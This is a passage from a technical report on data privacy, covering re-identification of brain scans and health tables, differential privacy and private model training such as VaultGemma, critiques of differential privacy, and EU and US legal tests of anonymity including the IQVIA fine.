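Distinctive data differ enough between people for someone to recognise the same brain in two datasets, but offer no obvious way to identify that person by name. Defaced scans, for example, scored 4 for distinguishing people and 2 for revealing identity. The group mainly argues that no public database of named brains exists to match them against. It concludes that, judging by the images alone, at least 38% of the 34 kinds of data could be shared with minimal restrictions, or up to 67% if borderline cases count.

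These ratings are expert judgements and do not measure the success of any attack. The first author recruited the initial participants, who then invited others. Researchers who work with brain scans also have an interest in sharing them easily. The ratings assume a brain and skull without visible abnormalities, which excludes patients with tumours or strokes. Developers of diagnostic models often need those patients' scans most.

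The lack of a public database also protects people only from attackers who have no named scans of their own. A hospital has many, and a technology company could obtain some through a partnership. *Simple Image Processing and Similarity Measures Can Link Data Samples across Databases* (Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues, 2026) reports that brain MRI scans can be linked across databases without sophisticated methods. Even without names, someone could use such links to combine what two datasets contain about the same person, as in the composition attacks on hospital tables.

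The consensus covers only images, but researchers usually share them with a table of the participants' ages, sexes and test scores. The measures from earlier sections apply directly to this table. In *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging*, Kibsgaard, Jwa and colleagues (2025) applied k-anonymity and related measures to such tables and found some problem in nearly every dataset, though serious ones were rare. They found that clinical scores posed little risk, while demographic details posed more because many participants had unique combinations of them. A table that includes birth dates and postal codes could still identify participants whose faces have been removed from the scans.

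## Differential privacy as a guarantee about the procedure

A failed re-identification test covers only the attack that someone tried, and a newer language model can make its result obsolete within months. Differential privacy limits every possible attack, including ones nobody has thought of, because it is a guarantee about the procedure that produced a release or model, whereas k-anonymity is a property of the released rows.

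### The definition and a noisy count

Suppose four of the hospital's eight patients returned, and the hospital wants to publish that count. A neighbour who knows every patient's outcome except the 42-year-old's could work out that outcome from the exact count. The hospital therefore adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each unit of distance from zero, and publishes 4.6.

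The neighbour knows of three other readmissions. If the 42-year-old returned, the true count is 4 and the noise was 0.6. If not, the true count is 3 and the noise was 1.6, which is e times less likely. If she previously considered the two possibilities equally likely, she is now 73% sure that the patient returned, which is as sure as any published number could make her.

The general definition has two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and every set S of possible outputs,

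Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The noisy count satisfies this with ε = 1 and δ = 0. For other calculations, the scale of the Laplace noise has to be the sensitivity divided by ε. The sensitivity is the most that one person's data can change the answer, which is 1 for a count.

The inequality contains no assumption about what the attacker knows, so it holds even against the neighbour who knew seven of the eight outcomes. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) points out that the data holder can also publish every detail of the method except the random numbers without weakening the guarantee. Minimality attacks, which exploit knowledge of the algorithm, therefore cannot break the guarantee.

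The disadvantage is that a recipient cannot verify the guarantee from the output. Anyone can count the rows of Release A to check that it is 2-anonymous, but the number 4.6 could have come from a procedure with or without the guarantee. The recipient has to examine the proof and the code, or trust someone who has examined them.

The guarantee also holds when the data are used repeatedly, although it weakens with each analysis. Further processing of the output does not weaken it, as with the post-processing argument for models, but the ε values of separate analyses add up to a total called the privacy budget. In an example from NIST (2023), the US standards institute, ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each together satisfy ε = 1. k-anonymity has no such rule, which is why two sets of age bands that each looked safe could together reveal a patient's outcome.

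δ allows the guarantee to fail in rare cases, and a careless choice of δ can make it worthless. In a file of n people, a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record in full can satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n. NIST's draft therefore recommends a δ far smaller than 1/n, or variants of the definition that rule out such failures. It also shows that ε means little without δ. One and the same guarantee can appear as ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻², or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰.

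### Limits on an attacker's certainty

When δ is 0, Bayes' rule implies that the output can multiply an attacker's odds that a record was in the data by at most e^ε. If the prior odds are even, the probability the attacker assigns to membership can therefore rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Greatest certainty, from 50% | Greatest certainty, from 1% | Greatest gap between true and false positive rates |
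|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 5 points |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 46 points |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 76 points |
| 3 | 95% | 17% | 91 points |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.9 points |

The last column gives (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1), the upper limit on the difference between the rates at which a membership inference attack flags members and non-members. The table's bounds guarantee substantial protection at ε = 1 but almost none at ε = 8, even against an attacker who initially thinks the person is unlikely to be in the data. *Differential Privacy* (2014) discusses the more extreme case of ε = 20 in its section on choosing ε. At that value, the inequality limits the probability of an output only if that probability would have been below about two in a billion without the person's data.

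These are upper limits, and an actual attack may achieve far less. A high limit therefore doesn't prove that a model leaks, but evidence that the model is safe has to come from another source.

### Tighter limits from the whole trade-off curve

Part of the problem with large values of ε comes from converting a procedure's guarantee to a single pair of ε and δ. Most procedures satisfy many such pairs, so one pair describes a procedure only roughly. The trade-off curve f(α) describes it more exactly, by giving the lowest false negative rate that any membership attack can achieve when its false positive rate is α.

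The limit on an attacker's accuracy can be much lower when it is calculated from the full privacy curve instead of from ε alone. Suppose a hospital publishes one statistic with Gaussian noise, set so that ε is 8 when δ is 10⁻⁵. For an attacker with even prior odds, the standard conversion from ε gives a limit of 99.97%, while the full curve gives about 80%. The 80% limit is an average over all possible outputs, and a rare output could still leave the attacker almost certain.

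Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, show that the same curve limits three other attacks. The attacker knows every record except one and has some idea of what the missing record might contain. The attacker may try to single out the record with a description that fits few candidates, infer one of its attributes, or reconstruct it to within a set tolerance. In each case,

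success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

where the baseline is the best chance of success without the output. A holder who doesn't know the baseline can use the largest gap between success and baseline that the curve allows.

Kulynych and colleagues applied this to the state-level figures of the 2020 US census, for which ε is 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard analysis, the release could improve an attribute inference attack by more than 99 percentage points. An earlier, more careful method lowers that limit to 73 points, and theirs lowers it to 52. An attacker could still gain a great deal in the worst case, but the guarantee limits that gain substantially.

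The gain depends on the baseline. If the curve has the shape that Gaussian noise produces, a maximum gain of 52 points means that an attacker with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success could reach about 1%. Kulynych and colleagues give a gain of less than 0.001 points for an attacker inferring a disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people. That is less reassuring than it looks, because even the original data could improve this attacker's accuracy by only 0.01 points. Someone who always guesses "no disease" is already right 99.99% of the time.

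They warn that a data holder could make a release look safer by assuming too low a baseline. The choice of baseline therefore needs the same scrutiny as the choice of quasi-identifiers.

Tighter limits also let the holder add less noise for the same calculated risk, about 20% less in the researchers' experiments. In one, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews, allowing an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record to rise by at most 15 percentage points. Because the new analysis required less noise to meet that limit, accuracy rose from 52%, hardly better than guessing between two classes, to 70%.

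### Private gradient training

A model is a more complicated output than a count, but the same idea applies. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records and computes a gradient, which is the list of small changes to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce its error. Private gradient training, usually called DP-SGD, works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch in which every record has the same small chance of inclusion.
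2. Compute the gradient gᵢ for each record separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). A gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth if C is 1, and one shorter than C stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
5. Update the model and repeat.
6. Calculate the ε and δ of the whole run from σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps.

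Clipping ensures that no record, however unusual, can move the sum by more than C. The noise then hides movements of that size. Random batches add protection because an attacker doesn't know which steps used a person's record. In the last stage, called accounting, modern software tracks the combined trade-off curve instead of adding up an ε for every step.

The noise affects every parameter, so large models need very large batches. For a model with a billion parameters and σ = 0.61, the noise has a total length of about 19,000C. If all the clipped gradients in a batch pointed the same way, their combined length could reach 10,000C for a batch of 10,000 and 500,000C for a batch of 500,000. *VaultGemma*, a Google Research blog post about the model described next, explains that the noise also makes training less stable and increases the computation required.

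### VaultGemma and private fine-tuning

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe the largest openly released language model that had been trained privately from the start. It has one billion parameters. Google trained it on the 13-trillion-token text collection behind its earlier Gemma 2 models, in 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch. The resulting certificate is unusually complete:

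| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Object | The training procedure that produced VaultGemma |
| Property | ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Attackers covered | Anyone who has the model, whatever else they know |
| Assumptions | The code samples, clips and adds noise as the proof requires; the random numbers stay secret |

Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is slightly more than one divided by the number of sequences. That looks dangerously large by the rule above, but the Gaussian noise in this training method does not produce the kind of failure that publishes a random record in full. According to NIST's draft, the choice of δ is less critical for such methods.

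To test for memorisation, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies. The earlier Gemma models all reproduced some text. The result is consistent with the guarantee, but the test covers only one kind of extraction.

The cost in performance was high:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
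|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that privately trained models now perform comparably to non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may be due to VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 data and design rather than to private training. The largest relative loss was on factual questions. This may be because many of the answers appear in only a few training sequences, and private training limits what a model can learn from each.

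Google does not appear to have released a larger successor. Its more recent work includes private fine-tuning, which *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents as a way for companies to protect a particular dataset from extraction. Private fine-tuning takes much less compute than private pre-training, but its guarantee does not cover anything the model learned before fine-tuning.

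*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports such an experiment with clinical notes, at values of ε from 0.22 to 6.37. Ordinary fine-tuning made GPT-2 noticeably better at predicting the notes it had trained on than other notes. With private fine-tuning, this difference almost disappeared, although the model still predicted clinical notes better than before. Private fine-tuning reduced accuracy on medical questions, but most of the loss came from adapting a strong general model to the notes, with or without privacy. At ε = 6.37, the simple formula would allow an attacker to be 99.8% certain, so the measured leakage was far below the formal limit.

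### Private synthetic data

A hospital that wants to share rows instead of a model can generate synthetic ones with differential privacy. Nnona's *CoRTeC* (2026) proposes using the whole privacy budget on one file of noisy counts. The method divides the records into groups by a fixed rule, for example by education and weekly working hours. For each group it publishes the size, the balance of outcomes and the distribution of every column for each outcome, along with outcome rates for various combinations of attributes. Anyone can then generate synthetic rows that match these counts, with or without a language model. Generating more rows causes no further privacy loss because the generator uses only the counts.

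At ε = 2, classifiers trained on the synthetic version of the Adult dataset came within 0.02 AUC of classifiers trained on an equally large sample of real records. On health survey data and bank marketing data, the average difference was at most 0.04. The trade-off was a poorer match for the relationships between pairs of columns. These results are encouraging, but earlier experiments showed that Adult is an easy dataset, and the method was designed to predict a known outcome.

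In *Aim High, Stay Private*, Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) made synthetic data from a study of about 600 university students who wore rings that tracked their sleep and heart rate. Even with names removed, the researchers could re-identify participants by linking two of the study's own datasets. They generated differentially private versions with ε from 1 to 100 and judged that ε = 5 kept adequate predictive utility while greatly reducing that risk.

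At ε = 5, the formal limit allows an attacker who starts at even odds to become 99.3% certain that a person is in the data, so it provides little support for the claim about risk. The case for ε = 5 therefore depends on the membership test, which looks for the synthetic record closest to the target. This test is rather weak, because other releases have passed distance tests while leaking information. Small studies face a harder choice than large ones, because the same noise affects results more when they are averaged over only 600 people.

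### The unit of protection and repeated facts

The definition refers to datasets that differ in "one person's data", but software usually protects one row. These are the same if each patient has one row. If a patient has six rows, one for each admission, an ε of 2 per row becomes 12 for the patient. Nnona's software therefore requires the data holder to declare the largest number of rows that one person can contribute.

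NIST's draft describes the choice of what unit of data to protect as more important in many ways than ε. Protecting individual taxi trips, for example, hides whether a passenger took one particular trip but may not hide where that passenger lives. The draft recommends protecting all of a person's data by default. A holder can do this by keeping only a limited number of rows per person and adding more noise.

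For text, even that may be impossible. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, but its training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues count repeated sequences separately. For a sequence with seven copies, simple addition gives an ε of 14. A fact about someone may also appear in different words in many documents. A patient's illness might be in her own discharge letter, her husband's medical history and a friend's e-mail. Deleting her letter would leave the illness in the other two, so the guarantee for that letter gives little assurance that the model won't reveal it.

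The differential privacy inequality does not require independent records, although critics say that differential privacy assumes them. Independence is needed to conclude from the inequality that an attacker can learn little about a person. If five relatives share a genetic condition, their records together can reveal the condition of any one of them, and the combined limit for five records is much weaker than the limit for one.

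Inferences from population patterns, as in Dwork's smoking example, are also outside the guarantee.

### Tuning, code and other gaps in the proof

Differential privacy does not certify utility. A procedure that ignores the data and publishes random numbers satisfies the definition with ε = 0. The predictive tests described earlier are still necessary, but they create another privacy problem if the holder runs them on private data.

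If the hospital publishes the best of 20 models, the choice reveals something about its patients, as with the models trained on Release B. If each model has ε = 1, simple addition gives a total of ε = 20 for the training runs, plus whatever the comparison reveals. Other accounting methods can give a smaller total, but a certificate that ignores tuning is false. The hospital can also tune on public data or fix the settings in advance.

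Published certificates differ in whether their accounting explicitly includes these choices. Nnona's automatic method for choosing groups reads the private data through noisy tables and counts them toward the privacy budget. Sinha and colleagues chose VaultGemma's settings by training many smaller models, including seven runs with different learning rates for each configuration. Their description of the accounting covers the final run and does not mention these experiments. If the experiments used the same text as the final run, the stated ε leaves out a small indirect leak.

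Lists of possible values can also leak information about individuals. Private tabular methods usually treat the list of categories as public, but Nnona acknowledges that some runs read it from the data. If a program took the list of countries from the Adult file, "Holland-Netherlands" would appear in the output because one person came from there, however much noise the program added to the count.

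Finally, the code has to do what the proof describes. A program that clips the average gradient of a batch instead of each record's gradient looks almost the same and can train a better model, but the proof doesn't apply to it. The accounting may also assume random batches while the program shuffles the file, which makes the true ε higher than the reported one. VaultGemma's developers built random sampling into their data pipeline for this reason. NIST recommends well-tested libraries over custom code. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes one such library, which includes tools for clipping, noise, accounting and auditing.

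*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais et al., 2025), the final version of NIST's guidance, gives organisations a way to examine such claims. The 2023 draft arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, with ε and the unit of protection at the top, correct algorithms and security below them, and access control and data collection at the bottom. A low ε does not help if someone can copy the original file or if the hospital publishes exact figures from the same data elsewhere.

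### Unequal accuracy costs

Noise of a given size causes a larger percentage error in the count for a small group than for a large one. In Nnona's release of the Adult data, the count for graduates who worked 40 hours a week was 762, with an average error of 25 people, or about 3%. For a group of 50 people, the same noise would cause an average error of 50%. The method leaves out groups whose noisy count falls below a set minimum, so the smallest groups may be missing from the release. Small groups also tend to stand out more, and Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final guidelines, told NIST that these groups may need more noise.

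Private training has the same effect on models, because it limits the memorisation that Feldman showed can be necessary for rare groups. If a model trained without a certain record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting that record's outcome, adding the record at ε = 1 can raise the chance to at most 2.7 in 1,000 (plus δ). The model can therefore learn about the group only from the records of several members.

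Clipping adds to the problem if unusual records tend to have long gradients, because it then shortens those gradients more than others. Kulynych and colleagues cite evidence that extra noise harms fairness and makes predictions less consistent, which is one reason they want to avoid adding more noise than the risk requires. If a data holder measures accuracy for each group on private records and publishes the results, those results also have to count towards the privacy budget.

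### Objections from disclosure control

The most persistent critics of differential privacy come from statistical disclosure control, and several helped develop the metrics described in earlier sections. In *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2020) argue that the method was designed to answer a few statistical questions, and that using it for data releases and machine learning leads to either poor privacy or poor utility.

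They first object to large values of ε. They report that Apple used 6 on Mac computers and 14 on iPhones, and that Google used up to 9 for browser data. Apple also added up the budget only within each day, while simple addition over a month of daily collection at 14 gives 420. Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, called values as high as 14 pointless. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022), which Krishnamurty Muralidhar wrote with Domingo-Ferrer and others, makes the same criticism of machine learning.

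Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues also object to the information loss. To publish one patient's age (anything from 0 to 100) with ε = 1, a hospital would have to add noise with an average size of 100 years, which would make the result useless. They also cite the 2016 experiment that introduced private gradient training, where accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images fell from 86% to 73% at ε = 8 and to 67% at ε = 2.

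A third objection is that ε does not correspond to any fixed level of confidentiality. *General Confidentiality and Utility Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (2020) explains that a calculation with low sensitivity needs little noise, so the published values can stay close to the original ones. A calculation with high sensitivity needs a lot of noise at the same ε. A holder therefore cannot tell from ε alone how much the data have changed.

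*How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* concludes that data holders who use a large ε still have to measure disclosure risk afterwards, which removes the main advantage of a guarantee. It recommends probabilistic k-anonymity for data releases. Another proposal from the same group, individual differential privacy, compares the actual dataset only with its neighbours, rather than comparing every possible pair of neighbouring datasets. It needs less noise, but its protection against membership disclosure does not extend to groups of people.

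### Replies to the critics

The objection to large values of ε is mostly correct, and supporters of differential privacy accept much of it. According to *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning about the guarantee becomes unsound when ε is large. NIST's draft describes ε ≤ 1 as a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases, and higher values as less clear-cut. Many deployments have used values between 1 and 20.

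Kulynych and colleagues provide the best answer, because they show that a large ε can overstate a procedure's risk. Their method estimates the risk more accurately, but it still gives a gain of up to 52 points for the state-level census figures, and the holder must decide whether that is acceptable. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* goes too far in the other direction when it calls for tests at any ε above zero because protection is perfect only at zero. The limit of 73% at ε = 1 is imperfect but holds without any test, whereas the 1/k limit of k-anonymity is also imperfect and depends on a correct list of quasi-identifiers.

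The example of the patient's age is sound, but modern methods add noise to counts or gradients, where one person has little influence, rather than publishing noisy records. CoRTeC's results at ε = 2 show that this can preserve performance well on a prediction task. VaultGemma's benchmarks show that the loss of performance can still be severe for a general-purpose model.

The third objection is to something differential privacy does by design. ε limits how much an output can depend on any one person, so a calculation that hardly depends on any individual needs little noise. A hospital can publish the average age of 100,000 patients almost exactly without exposing any of them. This would count as a failure if confidentiality were measured by how much the values changed.

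No method can publish an essentially unlimited number of accurate statistics and keep the underlying records confidential. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* makes this point in response to critics who wanted a moratorium on differential privacy, partly because it restricts how many statistics an agency can publish. An agency that refuses any limit has in effect decided not to protect the records. Differential privacy makes the privacy loss from each additional statistic explicit, while a data holder using other methods may not notice the loss until someone combines the releases.

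## What data protection law accepts as evidence of anonymity

A hospital that calls a release anonymous usually does so for a legal reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) therefore describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical. But the GDPR sets no value of k or ε that makes data anonymous. The legal test is what people could realistically do with the data, and a metric is only evidence about that.

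The main guidance on this question is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which updates an opinion from 2014. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted the guidelines for public consultation on 7 July 2026. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and the EDPB does not appear to have adopted a final version yet.

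### Anonymous for whom

The EDPB tests whether the information relates to a person and whether that person is identified or identifiable. Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, with or without their name. The likelihood of identification must be insignificant in reality, but it does not have to be zero.

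Whether data is personal can differ from one organisation to another, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) recounts that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders of Banco Popular Español. It passed them in coded form to Deloitte without mentioning this in its privacy statement. The court held that coded comments might not be personal data for a recipient without reasonable means of identifying who wrote them. The SRB still lost on its duty to inform people, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and the comments were personal data for the SRB at that point.

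The draft applies this reasoning to other transfers. If a hospital sends records to an independent research institute, whether they are personal data for the institute depends on whether it can identify patients. For a contractor that works on the hospital's instructions, the test is whether the hospital can identify them. A company that trains a model for the hospital therefore cannot call coded records anonymous just because it lacks the key. Data can also become personal for an organisation that cannot identify anyone if that organisation is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who can.

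Release A could therefore be anonymous for an outside developer but personal data for the hospital, which still has the original rows and can match most of them to released records.

### Attackers, laws and contracts

The abilities that count may include those of rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists and criminals. The EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody would want to identify the patients, because motives change and identification can happen by accident. A data holder can generally assume that people will obey the law, unless there is concrete evidence of a risk that they won't. In one of the draft's examples, a media company relies on the fact that hacking its servers is illegal. But its security is out of date and similar companies have suffered break-ins, so it has to upgrade its security and test again.

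Contracts can only complement technical measures. The EDPB may be more flexible in practice. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for search data that it called highly unique. However, the letter from the EDPB's chair (Talus, 2026) warns that the measures might not be sufficient in other cases.

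The EDPB offers two ways to carry out the assessment. Under the contextual approach, the data holder examines what each relevant person or organisation could do to identify people. This follows the legal standard exactly, but a holder who overlooks someone's abilities may wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous. Under the simplified approach, the holder considers whether identification is possible at all, regardless of who might attempt it. This can lead the holder to treat anonymous data as personal. A holder can start with the simplified approach and switch to the contextual one if they find a problem.

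In one example of the contextual approach, a research institute keeps a table of patients' diagnoses with their sex, year of birth and generalised postcode. Anyone who knew these details about a patient, and knew that the patient was in the table, could link the patient to a record. The institute considers who might obtain the table, including staff, hackers and public authorities, and concludes that none of them would know who was in it. In effect, it assumes a less informed attacker than the 1/k bound does. The argument depends on restricted access, because a public version would be available to the patients' neighbours.

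Genetic data are harder to assess in this way. Chatzitheodorou (2026) points out in *It's all 'relative'* that keeping a dataset from someone's relatives does not stop others from using the relatives' genetic information to identify that person.

### The three criteria and the metrics

Under either approach, the holder tests the data against three criteria.

| Criterion | Condition | Measures that bear on it | What they leave untested |
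|---|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of values belongs to one person | Counts of unique records; k-anonymity over all columns | Whether anyone could tie a unique record to a person |
| No Linkage | No record matches one about the same person elsewhere, with certainty or high likelihood | Trial record linkage; estimates of population uniqueness | Outside data that the tester lacks or did not consider |
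| No Inference | The data support no "specific and meaningful" inference | l-diversity; t-closeness; attribute and membership attacks; differential privacy | For all but the last, attacks that nobody has tried |

No Record Isolation resembles 2-anonymity but is stricter, because a record includes every value known to relate to one person, including sensitive attributes and values in separate rows. In the example that PPC Land describes, five patients each have a unique combination of sex, birth date, postcode and diagnosis. On this reading, even Release B fails. The 31-year-old is the only readmitted patient in the band 22–37, and the 55-year-old is the only patient in the band 42–62 who was not readmitted. A table with a hundred unaltered columns or a collection of letters will almost always fail.

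The draft illustrates No Linkage with a board game shop that deletes customers' names from its purchase records. The records fail the criterion because a public website lists the games that people own, and the combinations of games in the two sources match. A trial linkage based on age and postcode would have missed this. Adding noise may not prevent such matches, and the EDPB warns that it is difficult to tell whether the errors are large enough to do so. The criterion is easier to meet for facts that nobody records elsewhere, such as a temporary physiological state that many patients share.

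The No Inference criterion has the most exact definition, and it covers inferences that are specific and meaningful. An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data in question, and could not come from general knowledge or data about the population. For example, a bank may learn from old loan records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. Applying this pattern to a new customer does not violate the criterion, because the customer was never in the records.

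To check whether an inference relies on someone's record, the holder can produce the release with and without that record and compare what an attacker could conclude. Dwork's smoking example and the definition of differential privacy both rest on this comparison. Release A fails the test because, without the 42-year-old's row, the 48-year-old would be alone in a class. The hospital would then have to merge or delete the 48-year-old's row, and the neighbour could no longer be certain that the 42-year-old was readmitted.

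l-diversity and t-closeness check only the final table, so they cannot separate what comes from a person's record from what comes from the population. Attacks that compare people in the data with people outside it are better evidence. Differential privacy is better still when ε is small. The draft attaches no number to "insignificant" or "high likelihood", however, so a holder cannot read off an acceptable ε.

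Average attack scores fit this standard poorly. In another example, an attack infers salaries in a large organisation but gets only one right with significant confidence, and the attacker cannot tell which. This does not violate the criterion, but an attack that reliably picks out even one person can. The share of members identified at a very low false positive rate is therefore more relevant than the AUC.

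A dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it, and Fritz and Pfleger (2026) conclude that a low average risk is not enough.

### When a criterion fails

Data that pass all three criteria can "safely" count as anonymous, according to the EDPB's summary. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the holder has to investigate further.

For an isolated record, the holder checks whether anyone could use its uniqueness to single out a real person. PPC Land describes a cinema survey with 30 free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, but nothing connects them to an identifiable person, so the survey can still be anonymous. If records can be linked to another dataset, the holder tests the combined data against the three criteria again.

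This extra step is sensible, because a description can fit exactly one person by chance. Suppose a group has 365 members, each equally likely to have been born on any day of the year. If someone picks a date without seeing any data, the probability that exactly one member has that birthday is (364/365)³⁶⁴, or about 37%. Isolating a person therefore does not prove that a release leaked anything. In *What a Hybrid Legal-Technical Analysis Teaches Us About Privacy Regulation*, Altman, Cohen and colleagues (2021) identify a tension between a common theory of singling out and its mathematical analysis, and argue that lawyers and technical experts need to assess anonymity together. Before the draft appeared, some participants at a stakeholder event wanted the EDPB to reconsider the singling-out criterion, while others replied that online identifiers are personal data because companies use them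 to target individuals (EDPB, 2026).

A finding of anonymity can become outdated, so the EDPB recommends periodic reassessment. It expects AI agents to make identification faster and cheaper. The tests of older and newer language models on masked interviews support this advice.

The three criteria do not include information loss or predictive utility, so a release can be anonymous even if it is useless. Utility does matter under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to share search data with competitors. SCL's *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* quotes a recital under which protection should not substantially degrade the data's quality or usefulness. A company sharing data under the Act would therefore need evidence of both privacy and utility.

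### Trained models and Opinion 28/2024

In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, even if its developer never meant it to produce information about anyone. For the model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used: that someone extracts data about the person directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, and that someone obtains such data through queries, deliberately or by accident.

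National authorities decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, relying largely on the developer's documentation. Relevant evidence includes how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether training used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood attacks. The opinion lists membership inference, reconstruction and the reproduction of training text among the attacks to consider. De-identifying data before training therefore supports a claim that the model is anonymous, but is not enough to establish it.

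The post-processing argument supports training only on an anonymous release as a way to avoid this test, but the release has to be anonymous both for whoever trains the model and for everyone who can use it. If its anonymity depends on restricted access, as at the research institute, putting the model on a public website lets the neighbours whom the institute had excluded use it. If the hospital trains the model itself, the release is probably still personal data for the hospital, so the opinion applies. If the developer starts from a pre-trained model, the release is not the only source of information about the patients.

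The 2026 draft treats models and synthetic data as summaries of correlations in the original data. A user who already knows something about a person may be able to prompt a model to reveal more, and a specific and meaningful answer violates No Inference. A successful attack would not count if it relied only on population patterns, because the draft does not treat such a guess as meaningful. Slokom and colleagues' attack on the model of Dutch house moves may be an example, since it also worked on people outside the training data.

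A model trained on personal data can also be anonymous. Under the opinion, the GDPR does not apply to the later operation of such a model, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. Attacks on the finished model can therefore matter more legally than any measurement of the released data.

### The IQVIA database

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, rejected a claim that data were anonymous in decision no. 710, *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026* (2026). It fined IQVIA Solutions Italy, part of a multinational health data company, €7 million. The company's database covered about one million patients of 800 family doctors. An add-on extracted records from the doctors' software and sent them to IQVIA, which paid for the doctors' software subscriptions in return (Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*).

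IQVIA replaced patients' names with codes, but each patient kept the same code over time. According to the EDPB's summary, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the code linked each patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, examinations and vaccinations to their year of birth, sex and location. The Garante found that this made it possible to single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonable means.

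IQVIA relied partly on a risk assessment carried out by a company in its own group. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the assessment was based on k-anonymity and gave a final risk value of 3, which IQVIA called low. The Garante replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes and can leave a risk of singling someone out. Hardly any two patients will share twenty years of prescriptions, even though many may share a year of birth, sex and district.

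The database also failed because doctors had typed identifying details into free-text fields, which the add-on did not clean. No calculation on the structured columns could have detected these details. About 3,370 patients were directly identifiable, and the database also held health data for about 3,080 of them.

*EDPS v SRB* did not help IQVIA. According to Hennis, the Garante held that the company was not a mere recipient, because it had chosen the add-on, paid for the software and owned the database. A developer that designs the process for extracting its own training data could face the same objection. Hennis also reports that data are not anonymous if they fail any one of the tests of singling out, linkability and inference. That is stricter than the EDPB's draft, but the difference probably did not affect this case, since the draft treats data that include names as plainly personal.

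The Garante gave IQVIA 120 days either to make the processing lawful, if it wants to continue, or to have the doctors anonymise the records themselves. Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal.

### The two HIPAA routes

US law is more definite for hospitals. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) sets out two ways to de-identify data, and data that meet the requirements of either one fall outside the rule.

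The first, called Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove a fixed list of 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs, dates more precise than a year and most places smaller than a state. The hospital can keep exact ages up to 89, and the first three digits of a postal code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient. Under the US health department's guidance, merely knowing about re-identification research does not count as actual knowledge.

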